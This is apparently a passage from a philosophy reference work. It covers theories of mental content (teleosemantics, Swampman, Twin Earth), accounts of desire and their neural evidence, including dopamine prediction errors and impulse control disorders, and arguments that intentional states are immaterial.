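For the frog, there is no such asymmetry between flies and pellets. It can't tell them apart, so a change that stopped it from reacting to one would stop it from reacting to the other. Both reactions depend on its sensitivity to small, dark, moving things. On Fodor's theory, then, S seems to mean "something small, dark and moving", and snapping at a pellet is not a mistake. S might even mean a pattern of light on the retina, since flies cause S only by producing such a pattern. This second problem is less serious in Ana's case, because rain can affect her senses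 in indefinitely many ways.

Greenberg, in *Setting Asymmetric Dependence Straight*, objects that Fodor has to show that the laws governing actual people's mental symbols depend on one another in this way, and can't just consider imaginary thinkers who meet his conditions. The theory also risks being circular. Spray makes Ana think of rain only because rain does, and the obvious explanation is that her thought already *means* rain, which is what the theory was supposed to explain.

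### Biological function

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Theories of Mental Content* describes theories that make more use of biological function. On the usual account, the function of a heart is to pump blood because natural selection favoured earlier hearts for pumping it. A diseased heart still has this function even if it can no longer pump. Functions therefore provide a standard that a physical thing can fail to meet, which a theory of error needs.

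Ruth Millikan explains what a representation means by looking at the system that uses it. When a beaver slaps the water with its tail, other beavers dive. The splash means danger because diving helped earlier beavers when there was danger. In the same way, the prey-catching system fed the frog's ancestors only when the neural state S coincided with food. So S means "frog food here, now", and snapping at a pellet is a mistake. S only had to coincide with food often enough for frogs to benefit, not every time. S is about food rather than light on the retina because food is what benefited the frogs.

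However, an infected fly does the frog no good either, nor does a healthy one if a crow is nearby. Critics argue that on Millikan's theory S would have to mean "uninfected food with no crow nearby". She replies that the frog's visual system receives no signals about infections or crows, so it can't have the function of producing states that correspond to their absence.

Paul Pietroski's objection is harder to answer. He imagines creatures called kimu that evolve a state caused by red things. They enjoy being in this state, so every morning they climb a hill to see the red sunrise, which keeps them away from predators called snorf that hunt in the valley. Natural selection favours the state only for this reason, so on Millikan's theory the state means that there are no snorf around. But a kimu would walk into a crowd of snorf to reach a red flag, and may never have seen a snorf in its life.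 Millikan accepts this consequence, and distinguishes what a state represents from what causes it. Even so, we can predict that the kimu will approach the flag from its liking for red, but not from a desire to avoid snorf.

Karen Neander asks what the visual system evolved to respond to. The frog's eyes respond to size, darkness and movement but not to nutritional value, and natural selection can't favour a sensitivity that no ancestor had. She concludes that S means roughly "something small, dark and moving", and that the kimu represent red. On her view, a frog that snaps at a pellet doesn't misrepresent it, but a frog with brain damage that snaps at the experimenter's hand does misrepresent the hand. She answers the distality problem by arguing that the frog's visual system evolved to respond to patterns of light *as a means of* responding to objects, and not the other way round, so S represents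 the object.

Fodor objected that functions are indeterminate. If every fly in the pond is small, dark and moving, and everything small, dark and moving is a fly, it seems that the detector's function could equally well be to detect flies or to detect small, dark, moving things. The best reply is that two properties can always occur together even though only one of them matters to natural selection. Hearts both pump and thump, but only pumping explains why natural selection favoured them.

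But sometimes both make a difference. Frogs caught prey by reacting to small, dark, moving things, and they survived because the prey was nutritious. On Millikan's theory, the frog's neural state represents the food, while on Neander's it represents the food's appearance. Each theory gives a definite answer, so the problem of indeterminacy becomes a disagreement about which theory to accept. Neander's main argument is that vision scientists first explain how animals perceive the surface features of objects, and only then how they recognise what is behind those features. This is a good reason to accept her account of vision, but it is unclear whether the argument extends to other states.

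Others suggest that S means "fly" or "small, dark, moving food", and Dennett thinks it does not matter if there is no single answer. His view is reasonable for a frog, which cannot distinguish food from pellets. It is harder to accept for Ana, who will change her mind about the rain when she notices the hose. James Ross used the indeterminacy of physical processes to argue that thinking must be immaterial.

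### Swampman

In 1987 Donald Davidson imagined that particles collide by chance and form an exact physical copy of him. This "Swampman" greets Davidson's friends and talks about philosophy, and nobody notices the difference. But he has no ancestors and no past, so on Millikan's and Neander's theories his states have no functions and he believes nothing. Similarly, if a frog came into existence by chance, it would catch flies as well as any other frog, but its S would mean nothing. Many people find these conclusions hard to believe.

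Dretske replied with another example. Suppose a storm in a junkyard happens to assemble a copy of his old car, except that the "fuel gauge" doesn't respond to the fuel. Nobody designed the gauge to do anything, so it isn't broken, though we might want to say it is. In nature, only selection produces such intricate structures, so we tend to see functions wherever we see intricacy. Perhaps we credit Swampman with beliefs for the same reason.

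The strongest reply compares beliefs with water, and an earlier version of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Theories of Mental Content* sets it out in detail. A liquid that looked and tasted like water but had a different chemical composition would not be water, even if everyone called it that. Swampman's states might likewise resemble beliefs without being beliefs. If so, we should judge a theory by how well it explains real creatures rather than by our reaction to an imaginary one.

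This shows that Swampman does not refute these theories, but the comparison with water is imperfect. Water's chemical composition explains how it behaves, but a frog's evolutionary past does not help to move its tongue today, as Jacobson points out in *Anxiety about the internal*. Defenders answer that biologists classify things by their history. For example, they still call an organ a kidney after it has stopped working and its owner is on dialysis.

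Those who think Swampman has beliefs can define functions without reference to the past. Bence Nanay, for example, says roughly that a trait has the function of doing whatever would contribute to the organism's fitness. This account would allow Swampman to have beliefs, but it is controversial. A historical theory on which learning also creates functions could at least allow Swampman to acquire beliefs as he learns.

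### Role, resemblance and success

On a *causal role* theory, a state's content depends instead on its typical causes and effects now, including its effects on other states. In the frog, small, dark, moving things cause S, and S causes snapping. The closest translation is perhaps "something to snap at over there", which is as true of a pellet as of a fly. Ana's belief has a much richer role, since she infers from it that the match will be off. But if she learns that rain is slightly acidic, she will draw new inferences from her belief, and it is hard to say on this theory why its content has not changed too.

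The part of the role inside her head also leaves out any connection with actual rain. In *Success Semantics*, Shojaeenejad (2017) therefore follows Ned Block in using causal role to explain only *narrow* content, which depends on a person's internal states alone. *Broad* content also depends on the person's surroundings and needs another explanation.

An old objection to *resemblance* theories is that a photograph of Judy looks just as much like her identical twin Trudy, but is a photograph of Judy because she was in front of the camera. Modern versions compare structures. For example, the frog's brain contains a map of its visual field, in which neighbouring places correspond to neighbouring places in front of the frog. This can explain how S represents *where* something is, but not *what* S represents as being there, because the map would be the same for a fly and a pellet. The same structure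 can also match many other things, including the image on the retina.

Jacobson adds that resemblance comes in degrees, while beliefs are true or false. A commenter on her post replied that degrees are enough for a sort of content. If it is already settled which aircraft a model represents, the model can be more or less accurate. But then something other than resemblance has to settle which aircraft it represents. Nicholas Shea's theory combines correspondence with function. Roughly, a structure represents something if a system relies on the correspondence between them to produce results that evolution, learning or survival has stabilised. Because the theory uses function, it inherits some of the difficulties about function.

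*Success semantics* develops Frank Ramsey's ideas about belief and action. On this theory, the content of a belief is the condition under which the actions the belief causes would satisfy the believer's desires. If the frog wants food, snapping succeeds only when there is food in front of it, so S means "food", and the frog makes a mistake when it snaps at the pellet. However, it is doubtful whether a frog has desires separate from states like S.

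A further problem is that Ana's success in staying dry does not require rain. If she takes her umbrella, she will stay dry even if the sun shines all day. And if it does rain, she may still get wet because her umbrella leaks. One could look at other actions that the belief causes. If she doesn't water the garden because she expects rain, her plants will get the water they need only if it rains. Shojaeenejad starts with whole sets of beliefs and, following Nanay, requires only that true beliefs make success more likely, not that they guarantee it.

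The theory may also be circular, because it explains the content of beliefs in terms of desires, which have content too. Shojaeenejad tries to avoid this by starting from simple desires for experiences, such as the desire to taste chocolate, whose content does not depend on any beliefs.

### Twin Earth and arthritis

In 1975 Hilary Putnam imagined a planet, Twin Earth, that is just like Earth except that the liquid in its rivers and clouds is not H₂O. It has a different composition, which Putnam called XYZ, but it looks and tastes the same. Suppose that a Twin Ana lives there, with the same brain states as Ana, and that neither of them knows any chemistry. Both say "it will rain". Ana's belief is true only if H₂O falls from the sky, and Twin Ana's is true only if XYZ does. So they believe different things, although their brains do not differ. (Brains contain water, so they could not be exact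 copies, but the argument would work just as well with a metal that brains don't contain.)

In Tyler Burge's 1979 example about language, a man with arthritis in several joints tells his doctor that it has spread to his thigh. The doctor explains that only joints can have arthritis, and the man accepts that he was wrong. If his body and experiences had been the same, but everyone around him had used "arthritis" for a wider range of ailments, including the one in his thigh, he would have been right. His belief would have been about that wider condition, which David (2002), in *Content Essentialism*, calls "tarthritis".

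The man accepts the doctor's correction as information about his disease, and people often have beliefs about things they can't define correctly. Both facts count against the objection that he was only wrong about a word.

If these arguments work, what Ana believes depends partly on her surroundings, and someone who could examine only her brain might be unable to tell what her belief is about. Her belief could still be in her brain. Davidson compared beliefs to sunburn, which is a condition of the skin but counts as sunburn only because the sun caused it. Similarly, the vehicle of Ana's belief could be entirely neural even if its content depends on what falls from the clouds.

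### Whether a belief has its content essentially

A thing has a feature *essentially* if it could not have existed without that feature. If Ana's belief about rain could have been about something else, it does not have its content essentially. The idea that the same belief could have had a different content may sound absurd. David thinks this is because "belief" can refer to a proposition, a type of state or a token of that type.

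A proposition could not have been a different proposition, and believing that it will rain, as a type of state, could not have been believing that it will snow. The hard question is about tokens, the particular instances of such states in individual people. If Ana's token of the belief that it will rain is like an inner sentence, it could have meant something else, just as the written word "rain" could have meant snow.

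David separates two claims that are easy to confuse. In logical notation, where □ means "necessarily" and ∀x means "for every x", they are:

1. □∀x (x is a belief that it will rain → x has the content that it will rain)
2. ∀x (x is a belief that it will rain → □ x has the content that it will rain)

Everyone accepts (1), just as everyone accepts that, necessarily, any husband of Mary's is married to Mary. But the man who married Mary could have stayed single, and (2) may be false in the same way.

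On Twin Earth, a brain state just like Ana's has a different content, and presumably her own would have had that content if she had grown up there. So if her belief is a token brain state, it does not have its content essentially. Burge argues that beliefs do have their contents essentially, since people ordinarily tell beliefs apart by their contents, and concludes that beliefs are not brain states. David replies that when people say they "hold the same belief", they are usually talking about propositions, so the way they tell beliefs apart shows little about token beliefs.

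Given the same distinction, the slogan that "mental states are not in the head" does not follow from Putnam's and Burge's arguments alone. They argue that the *content* of Ana's state depends on her surroundings. Concluding that *which state she is in* also depends on them requires assuming that the state has its content essentially.

A physicalist could also identify Ana's belief with a larger physical state that includes parts of her environment. This keeps token identity, but her belief is then no longer just in her brain. It seems simpler to deny (2). U. T. Place's packing case is a table although it might never have become one, and a brain state could similarly be a belief about rain although it might never have been one.

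David assumes, as Davidson did, that a token is a concrete particular with no logical structure. On Jaegwon Kim's view, it is more like a combination of a person (Ana), a property (believing that it will rain) and a time. Such a token could be identical with a neural one only if the mental and neural properties were identical, so token identity would imply type identity.

Dualism does not make (2) any more plausible either. If Ana's belief were a state of an immaterial soul, one could still ask why that state had to be about rain.

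### Content from conscious experience

Some philosophers instead defend theories of *phenomenal intentionality*, on which the basic kind of content comes from conscious experience. In 2002, Terence Horgan and John Tienson argued that what an experience is like is enough to give it content. When Ana sees a grey cloud, it looks to her as though something grey is there, and on their view this requires no further fact about causes or evolution. They also think that conscious thoughts have a character of their own. Hearing "I saw her duck" as about a bird feels different from hearing it as about a movement, though the words sound the same. In her 2018 book *The Phenomenal Basis of Intentionality*, Angela Mendelovici argues that all original content comes from consciousness.

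This view fits many people's reaction to Swampman. If consciousness depends only on the present state of the brain, he has experiences as soon as he exists, and it is hard to see how he could have a sensation of red without something seeming red to him. The view also gives the frog's state a content that does not depend on anyone's choice of function. If the frog has an experience when it sees a fly, S represents whatever that experience presents, perhaps a dark moving speck. But nobody knows what a frog experiences, and if it has no experience, S has no original content.

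Standing beliefs are the main difficulty, because Ana still has her belief about rain during dreamless sleep, when nothing in her experience is about rain. John Searle answered that an unconscious state has content because it could become conscious. But the stored state that would produce Ana's conscious thought might be very unlike that thought. It is also unclear why being able to cause a thought about rain should make the stored state itself about rain, since an alarm clock can cause such a thought too.

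Mendelovici denies that standing beliefs have original content, and allows them at most derived content, which depends on how people are disposed to describe themselves. This is consistent, but the part of the theory that explains content directly then leaves out most beliefs, since most are standing ones. Twin Earth is a further difficulty, because Ana and Twin Ana may have the same experiences, so experience alone does not explain why one has a belief about H₂O and the other about XYZ.

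Theories of phenomenal intentionality, like Schwitzgebel's account of belief, are compatible with physicalism only if experiences are physical.

### How much of aboutness has an explanation

Naturalistic theories have made the most progress with simple perception. They show how a physical state could be about something at a distance, and how it could be wrong, without assuming that anyone interprets it. But they still differ on what the frog's state means. Egan, in *The Elusive Role of Normal-Proper Function in Cognitive Science*, notes that Neander's theory covers only low-level cognition that does not involve concepts. In a comment on the blog post *Was Psychosemantics a Failure?*, Egan wrote that no existing informational or teleological theory picks out contents as precise as those we assume mental representations have.

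Ana's belief about tomorrow's rain is much harder to explain than the frog's state. Perhaps she can think about rain because she has learned to recognise it. But neither tomorrow nor a unicorn has ever caused anyone to think about it. Quarks are everywhere, so no creature evolved a state that responds to quarks in particular. The earlier version of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on teleological theories acknowledges that no naturalistic theory yet fully explains how people think about democracy, virtue or quarks.

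One approach is to build complex concepts from simple ones, but philosophers disagree about which concepts are simple and how the others are built from them. Millikan relies on learning instead. An octopus has a mechanism for matching its skin to its surroundings, and this gives each new pattern a function, even if no octopus has ever produced that pattern. Similarly, she thinks, a mechanism that evolved for recognising faces can acquire the function of recognising one particular person. This could help explain how Ana acquired a concept of her neighbour, but a concept of democracy would need a much longer explanation.

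These gaps do not show that content is immaterial. Philosophers have worked seriously on naturalistic theories for only a few decades, and dualists must also explain why an immaterial state is about one thing rather than another. But for now, a physicalist who says that Ana's brain state is about rain is relying on general reasons for physicalism and on partial accounts of simpler cases.

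## What a desire is and how the brain might realise one

Ana wants to stay dry, so she tends to take her umbrella, to be pleased when she arrives at work dry, to think of staying dry as a good thing, and to notice awnings when it rains. Philosophers disagree about which of these tendencies make her state a desire and which merely come with it. Functionalists such as Lewis can count them all and require only that a state have enough, but each of the other main accounts defines desire by just one. The choice affects what neuroscientists should look for, because the parts of the brain that prepare a movement may differ from those that produce pleasure.

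These accounts mostly concern *intrinsic* desires, desires for something for its own sake. Ana wants her umbrella only to stay dry, so that desire is *instrumental*, and she could arrive at it by reasoning.

### Acting, enjoying and seeming good

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Desire* (2009), the most widely held theory is that to desire something is to be disposed to act. Being disposed to bring the thing about is not enough, because a woman with a stutter is disposed to stutter without wanting to. Most defenders therefore say that people desire something if they are disposed to take whatever actions they *believe* are likely to bring it about. Dennis Stampe's counterexample is a tennis player who believes that serving in a certain way will make him double fault. He may get so nervous that he serves in just that way, though he does not want to double fault. Ruth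 Millikan and David Papineau avoid the problem by saying that a desire has the *function* of causing actions that satisfy it. The tennis player's belief may cause a double fault, but that is not its function.

This theory can account for an addict who keeps seeking a drug he no longer enjoys, because he is disposed to get it. It has more trouble with desires that no action can serve. Suppose Ana has applied for a grant and wants the committee to choose her regardless of anything she does, so lobbying the committee would not give her what she wants. Other people want never to have been born, or want pi to be a rational number. A defender of the theory can say that these are wishes rather than desires, or that the disposition to act exists but sensible people don't act on it. Calling them wishes is plausible for pi but less so for Ana, who may feel and think about the grant just as she would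 if she could influence the result.

On the pleasure-based theory, to desire something is to be disposed to feel pleasure when it seems to be so and displeasure when it seems not to be. This easily covers the grant. Galen Strawson, who defends the theory, imagines creatures that can feel but have never been able to act, and thinks they would want whatever would please them. The addict is the difficult case for this theory, because the drug gives him no pleasure. A defender might point to his distress when he goes without it, but that doesn't cover addicts who relapse long after withdrawal, when they are not suffering and do not expect to enjoy the drug. Another objection is that people seem to feel pleasure because they got what they wanted, and an effect of a desire can't be the desire itself.

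A third theory is that to desire something is to believe that it is good. Lewis raised a mathematical objection to one version of it. Suppose that how much Ana wants to do A always equals how probable she thinks it is that A is good. Call the proposition that A is good G. In the decision theory that Lewis used, how much she wants to do A depends on how good things would be if she did it, so learning that she will do A does not change it. The theory therefore requires that learning A never change her probability for G either:

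P(G | A) = P(G)

Suppose that Ana gives A and G a probability of ½ each and treats them as independent, so that the equation is true. A reliable friend then tells her that at least one of them is true. This rules out one of four equally likely cases, and G is true in two of the remaining three, so P(G) rises to ⅔. But P(G | A) is still ½, because A already guarantees that at least one of them is true. The equation is now false, even though Ana has reasoned correctly from ordinary information. Other philosophers have tried to avoid this result by stating the link between desire and belief differently.

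Stampe and Graham Oddie avoid it by saying that what someone desires *appears* good to them, whatever they believe. Two lines can look unequal to someone who knows they are equal, and a drug might similarly appear good to an addict who believes it is bad for him. But if the only evidence that the drug appears good is that he feels drawn to it, saying that it appears good merely redescribes his craving. Animals are also a problem for the theory, because rats seem to want to get away from cats, though it is doubtful that they represent anything as good.

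### Desire as what drives learning

Timothy Schroeder argues from neuroscience that a single brain structure, the reward system that releases dopamine, is a common cause of action, pleasure and some other things people associate with desire. He also argues that this system's output is a form of unconscious learning. On his theory, to desire something is to use representations of it to drive this learning.

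*How AI Systems Can Be Blameworthy* (Altehenger, Menges and Schulte, 2024) illustrates the theory with Louis, who is dancing with Ella. She moves her left foot forward, he moves his right foot back, and she smiles. When Louis sees the smile, his brain becomes more likely to release a learning signal. The signal strengthens the connection between seeing her step and making his own, so he is more likely to respond the same way next time. On this theory, Louis intrinsically desires that people smile at him because his learning system responds to smiles in this way.

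The theory can explain Ana's desire about the grant, since good news from the committee could drive learning in her brain even if nothing she did influenced it. Its implications for the addict are less clear. Amphetamine, for example, releases dopamine chemically, whether or not the brain represents anything as a reward. That could strengthen the addict's habit of taking the drug without giving him a desire for it in Schroeder's sense. He would have that desire only if his brain also responded to the representation of *taking the drug* the way Louis's brain responds to smiles.

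The theory has the advantage of separating a desire's strength from how much it shows. A sleepy father may do less for his child than usual without caring any less about her welfare. But the theory also implies that a creature unable to move, or to feel glad or sorry, could want sunny days. Schroeder can reply that scientists may discover what desire is, as chemists discovered what water is. The comparison is limited, because a state that never made anyone act or feel pleased would lack almost everything that leads people to speak of desire.

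### What dopamine neurons signal

In the 1990s Wolfram Schultz and his colleagues recorded from dopamine neurons in monkeys that were learning to expect juice after a signal such as a light. At first, many of the neurons fired in a burst when the juice came. After training, they fired when the light came on instead. If the juice then didn't come, their firing dropped below its usual rate at about the time the juice was due.

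The standard explanation is that these neurons signal a *reward prediction error*:

- error = reward received − reward expected
- new expectation = old expectation + learning rate × error

Suppose the juice is worth 1, the learning rate is 0.5, and the monkey at first expects nothing after the light. On the fourth trial, the experimenter withholds the juice.

| Trial | Reward expected after the light | Reward received | Error | New expectation |
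|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0.5 |
| 2 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.75 |
| 3 | 0.75 | 1 | 0.25 | 0.875 |
| 4 | 0.875 | 0 | −0.875 | 0.4375 |

As the monkey learns to expect the juice, the burst when it arrives shrinks, and firing drops if the juice doesn't come. The burst at the light grows, because the light signals juice and comes without warning.

This signal is not a desire for juice. An error of 0.5 could come from juice worth 1 that the monkey half expected, or from a raisin worth 0.5 that it did not expect at all. Someone who recorded only these neurons could not tell what the monkey wanted, or separate how much it wanted something from how much it expected to get it. If the model includes the desire, it is in whatever makes the monkey's brain count juice as worth 1, which the model assumes and does not explain. Schroeder's theory also locates the desire there.

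### Wanting without liking

Carolyn Morillo agreed with Schroeder that the dopamine system underlies desire, but thought that its activity *is* pleasure. Experiments by the psychologist Kent Berridge are evidence against this view. Rats seem to show which tastes they enjoy by licking their lips at sweet ones and gaping at bitter ones, much as human babies do. Berridge and Terry Robinson used a toxin to destroy nearly all the dopamine in the relevant parts of rats' brains. The rats stopped eating and had to be fed by tube, but they still licked their lips when the experimenters put sugar solution in their mouths. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes, this suggests that animals without a working reward system can still enjoy tastes.

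Berridge and Elliot Valenstein had earlier found the opposite combination in rats. Electrically stimulating the hypothalamus made the rats eat more but did not make them show more signs of pleasure at sweet tastes. Berridge concluded that the brain has separate mechanisms for "wanting" a reward and "liking" it.

The addict seeks something he does not enjoy. The rats without dopamine show the opposite pattern, since they ignored food they seemed to enjoy. A pleasure-based theory seems to imply that they wanted this food, which is hard to believe. However, the argument assumes that the rats' facial movements showed pleasure. Rats make similar movements even after surgeons have disconnected the forebrain from the brainstem, so the movements could be closer to reflexes.

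The evidence from human addiction does not depend on faces. Yon, Heyes and Press (2020), in *Beliefs and desires in the predictive brain*, cite research on people who expect a drug to be unrewarding but still feel a strong compulsion to take it. But Berridge's "wanting" is narrower than ordinary desire. It is a pull towards a reward or something associated with it, such as the sight of a syringe. An addict can feel this pull while having an ordinary desire to quit, and Ana can want to stay dry without feeling any pull.

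### Compulsive gambling and buying

A desire with content has conditions that determine whether the person has got what they wanted. If Nora wants tea, for example, drinking a cup soon may satisfy her desire, but owning a cup that she never drinks will not. A general drive, such as restlessness or a heightened appetite for excitement, need not have such conditions. Drugs that act on the dopamine system provide some evidence about whether that system controls desires with content or general drives.

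Parkinson's disease destroys neurons that produce dopamine. Many patients take levodopa, which the brain converts into dopamine, or *dopamine agonists*, which stimulate dopamine receptors directly. In 2010 Daniel Weintraub and his colleagues reported a study of 3,090 patients in the United States and Canada. According to NEJM Clinician's *More data on dopamine agonist–associated impulse control disorders*, a manufacturer supported the study, and the researchers chose patients at random during scheduled visits to specialist clinics. They interviewed the patients to look for problem gambling, compulsive buying, compulsive sexual behaviour and binge eating. At least one of these disorders affected 17.1 per cent of the patients taking an agonist and 6.9 per cent of the others.

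According to MDedge, a medical news site, an earlier conference poster reported that compulsive buying affected 7.2 per cent of patients on agonists and 2.9 per cent of the rest, while pathological gambling affected 3.5 per cent and 1.6 per cent. The published paper gives a higher overall rate for gambling, 5.0 per cent of all patients, apparently because it also includes milder cases.

A survey like this can't show that the drugs caused the behaviour. The disorders were more common in younger patients, for instance, and doctors tend to prescribe agonists to younger patients. But other evidence suggests that the drugs were a cause. Two studies found that patients who had not yet started treatment were no more likely than healthy people to have such symptoms, and case reports describe patients whose symptoms stopped when they reduced or gave up the drug. The German guideline *Diagnostics and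 treatment of impulse control disorders, psychosis and delirium* cites a French study in which 46 per cent of patients taking agonists developed a disorder within five years.

Dopamine agonists seem to make some patients gamble and others shop. The chemistry of the drugs doesn't specify either activity, so the content of these desires must come from somewhere else, such as the patient's history. A personal or family history of gambling was one of the risk factors. The drugs also do not seem to strengthen every desire equally. In Weintraub's study, 13.6 per cent of patients had at least one impulse control disorder and only 3.9 per cent had two or more, so about seven in ten of those affected had just one. The most natural explanation is that agonists amplify desires, or habits, that already have a content.

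Agonists may also change what patients expect. Some experiments suggest that they make patients learn more from gains and less from losses. If the monkey's brain had not registered the missing juice on the fourth trial, the monkey would have gone on expecting 0.875. Similarly, a gambler who learns too little from his losses might keep betting because he overestimates his chances, even though he wants money no more than before. The drug would then have changed his beliefs as well as, or instead of, his desires.

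### Recordings of food preoccupation

*Brain activity associated with breakthrough food preoccupation in an individual on tirzepatide* (Choi, Nho and colleagues, 2025) describes recordings from inside the nucleus accumbens, a region of the reward system, in three women with severe obesity who often lost control of their eating. When a participant craved food, she swiped a magnet over a device in her skull, which saved the previous one or two minutes of activity and a shorter period afterwards. She also rated her craving and hunger from 1 to 5. The researchers compared these recordings with recordings from times when she was relaxed or likely to be resting.

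In two of the women, slow activity (7 Hz or below) was stronger during severe food preoccupation than at rest. The third was taking a high dose of tirzepatide for diabetes. Many patients say that such drugs quieten "food noise", or constant thoughts about food. From the second to the fourth month after surgery, she reported only five severe episodes, and slow activity during them did not differ reliably from its level at rest. From the fifth to the seventh month, she reported eleven, although she was taking the maximum dose, and slow activity was clearly stronger during them than at rest.

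The study had only one patient and no control condition, and Choi and colleagues accept that recovery from surgery or the passing of time could explain the change. The statistics also look stronger than they are. The P value for the left side in the later months was about 10⁻²², but the comparison used about 200 five-second segments from only six recorded episodes, and segments from the same episode are likely to resemble one another.

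Even if the pattern is real, the slow activity is not the craving itself. The woman had severe episodes without the extra activity in the early months, and so did the other two women after several months of electrical stimulation. Choi and colleagues suggest that the activity reflects a heightened propensity to severe food preoccupation, which would make it more like a general drive than a particular desire.

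According to Penn Medicine's *Tirzepatide may only temporarily suppress brain activity involved in 'food noise'* (2025), earlier research by the same group found this activity before food preoccupation but not when people were just hungry before a meal. That would make the activity more specific than a need for food. The new study can't confirm this because it classed episodes by craving, regardless of hunger. It also didn't compare cravings for different foods. The woman was preoccupied with both packaged cupcakes and roast beef sandwiches. If the activity was the same for both, it could not be what made a craving about one food rather than the other.

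### Are desires predictions?

This section has so far treated desire and belief as different kinds of state, even where one signal depends on both. Some *predictive processing* theorists, including the neuroscientist Karl Friston and the philosopher Andy Clark, deny that they differ in any essential way. On their view, the brain constantly predicts its sensory input and tries to reduce any mismatch. It can do this by changing the prediction, which is perception, or by moving the body until the prediction comes true, which is action. A hungry rat would press a lever because it predicts that it will not be hungry and so predicts that it will press. Ana would take her umbrella because her brain predicts that she will be dry.

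These theorists use *precision*, the weight that the brain gives to a prediction or to the evidence, to explain why the brain sometimes acts instead of changing its prediction. Suppose that Ana's hand is at her side, 30 centimetres from a mug. Her brain predicts that the hand is at the mug, and gives this prediction a weight of 0.9 and her senses a weight of 0.1. It therefore estimates that her hand has already moved 0.9 × 30 = 27 centimetres. Her reflexes then move the hand until her senses agree with the prediction.

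Yon and colleagues object that a single state can't do both jobs at once. The more weight Ana's brain gives to the prediction, the less it gives to the evidence, so while she reaches, she should barely be able to sense where her hand really is. But people can track their hands as they reach, and correct the movement if something disturbs it. To do this, Ana needs one state that represents where her hand is and another that represents where it should go. Yon and colleagues allow that some levels of the brain may not distinguish between the two, but deny that this could be true of every level.

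They also argue that the theory makes addiction hard to explain, because addicts can feel compelled to take a drug that they expect to be unrewarding. This objection is weaker, because a predictive-processing theorist could say that the addict makes two predictions, that he will take the drug and that it will be unrewarding.

Some newer models contain separate predictions about the world and about the actions a creature might take. Yon and colleagues would welcome a theory that identified these with beliefs and desires, but point out that it would bring back the distinction that Friston and Clark wanted to remove. The disagreement would then be partly about words, because a prediction that persists despite contrary evidence and moves the body until it comes true has the direction of fit of a desire, even if theorists call it a prediction.

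Ana's grant is a harder case for them, because she can't act to make the prediction come true. She may be almost certain that the committee will turn her down and still want the grant. If her desire is a prediction that she will get it, her brain predicts both outcomes at once, and prediction alone can't explain why she hopes for one and merely expects the other.

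## Arguments that intentional states are immaterial

Most philosophers who think beliefs are immaterial accept that a person needs a working brain to believe it will rain tomorrow. But they deny that the belief could be something in the brain, or at least that it could be nothing more than that. Materialists have only partial accounts of how a neural state could be about tomorrow's rain, and immaterialists argue that no such account could ever be complete.

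### Brentano's thesis

In 1874 Franz Brentano wrote that every mental phenomenon contains an object. A person who loves must love something, and a person who judges must affirm or deny something. He thought nothing physical was like this. At first he held that such objects have a special kind of existence in the mind, so that a child who hopes to meet a unicorn has a unicorn in her mind as the object of her hope. As Bealer explains in *Materialism and the Logical Structure of Intentionality*, Brentano had given up this idea by 1911, and his student Edmund Husserl called it absurd to separate the object of a thought from the real object. When Ana thinks about her neighbour, for example, she is thinking about the man himself, not a mental stand-in for him.

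Without the special kind of existence, Brentano's argument is short:

1. Beliefs and desires are about things.
2. Nothing purely physical is about anything.
3. So beliefs and desires are not purely physical.

A vending machine that displays "Out of Order" seems to be a counterexample to the second premise, because the display is about the machine. The usual reply comes from the philosopher Paul Grice, who explained the meaning of words and signs in terms of people's intentions. On his view, the display is about the machine only because the manufacturer meant it to tell customers something. This answers the vending machine example but doesn't show that brain states can't be about things. Someone who thinks that beliefs are brain states already thinks that some physical states are about things, so the second premise needs a reason that a materialist could accept.

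Roderick Chisholm looked for a difference between intentional states and physical ones in the logic of the sentences that report beliefs and desires. "Ana believes that it will rain" does not imply that it will rain, or that it won't, whereas "the clouds made it rain" implies that it rained. If all reports of intentional states had such features and no physical descriptions did, that would suggest a real division. But "it is possible that it will rain" also leaves open whether it will, and is not about anybody's mind. Bealer reports that Chisholm eventually stopped looking for purely logical criteria and used psychological notions, such as conceiving of something, in his definitions, which therefore explain aboutness in terms of states that already have it.

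Even a perfect criterion would only have distinguished two kinds of sentence. Nobody can translate "Ana has a mortgage" into the language of physics either, though the physical facts may be enough to make it true.

### Bealer's dilemma

George Bealer asks what believing, wanting and deciding have in common that makes them all intentional. He argues that materialists are in trouble whether or not this question has an answer:

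1. Either there is a general account, in non-intentional terms, of what makes a state intentional, or there is none.
2. If there is none, being intentional is a property that is not physical.
3. If there is one, it must include natural relations between individuals and propositions.
4. The physical sciences recognise no such relations.
5. So, either way, intentional states involve something non-physical.

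Bealer thinks that this argument would work even if materialists could explain belief, desire and every other familiar attitude one at a time. They might then say that being intentional is just being a belief, or a desire, or a regret, and so on. But other possible creatures might have attitudes we have never heard of. Bealer compares a materialist who claims to have finished the list to blind and deaf creatures who claim to know every possible kind of sensation. We also can't learn from the list what Ana's belief and her desire have in common, only that one is a belief and the other a desire.

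The word "natural" in the third premise excludes artificial constructions. Being green is a natural property, but being green until 2050 and blue afterwards is not. Similarly, one could define a relation that holds between every person and every proposition. Ana would have this relation to the proposition that snow is black, but that would not give her any attitude towards it. Bealer argues that a functionalist definition of intentional relations in general will include such artificial relations unless it explicitly requires the relations to be natural.

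He uses the belief that he has two shoes on to illustrate what is special about these relations. He might not have had this belief, and he could have it whether or not it was true. He could also believe that he has two shoes on without believing that he has ⁷√128 shoes on, even though ⁷√128 equals 2 and the two propositions therefore cannot differ in truth.

A materialist can object to the fourth premise on the grounds that physics also relates things to abstract objects. A bag with a mass of two kilograms stands in a relation to the number two, and David Lewis compared believing to temperature for this reason. Bealer's example of the shoes suggests a reply. A bag that has a mass of 2 kilograms also has a mass of ⁷√128 kilograms, because these are the same number, but someone can believe that the bag has a mass of 2 kilograms without believing that it has a mass of ⁷√128 kilograms.

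Representationalists can explain this difference physically. A person may have a token of I HAVE TWO SHOES ON in his belief box and no token of the sentence about the seventh root. Tokens of the two sentences would be different physical states, with different parts and effects.

Bealer replies that we would not call a relation like believing physical even if someone could define it in physical terms. This protects the fourth premise but makes the conclusion much weaker. He imagines two mathematicians with very different bodies who think exactly the same thoughts about logic all their lives, and says they are alike in a way materialists overlook. But soft materialists already say that different physical states can realise the same belief. If the physical facts are enough to give both mathematicians their thoughts, nothing immaterial is involved in the sense that matters to a soft materialist.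 Bealer himself notes that some philosophers who now call themselves materialists might accept his views.

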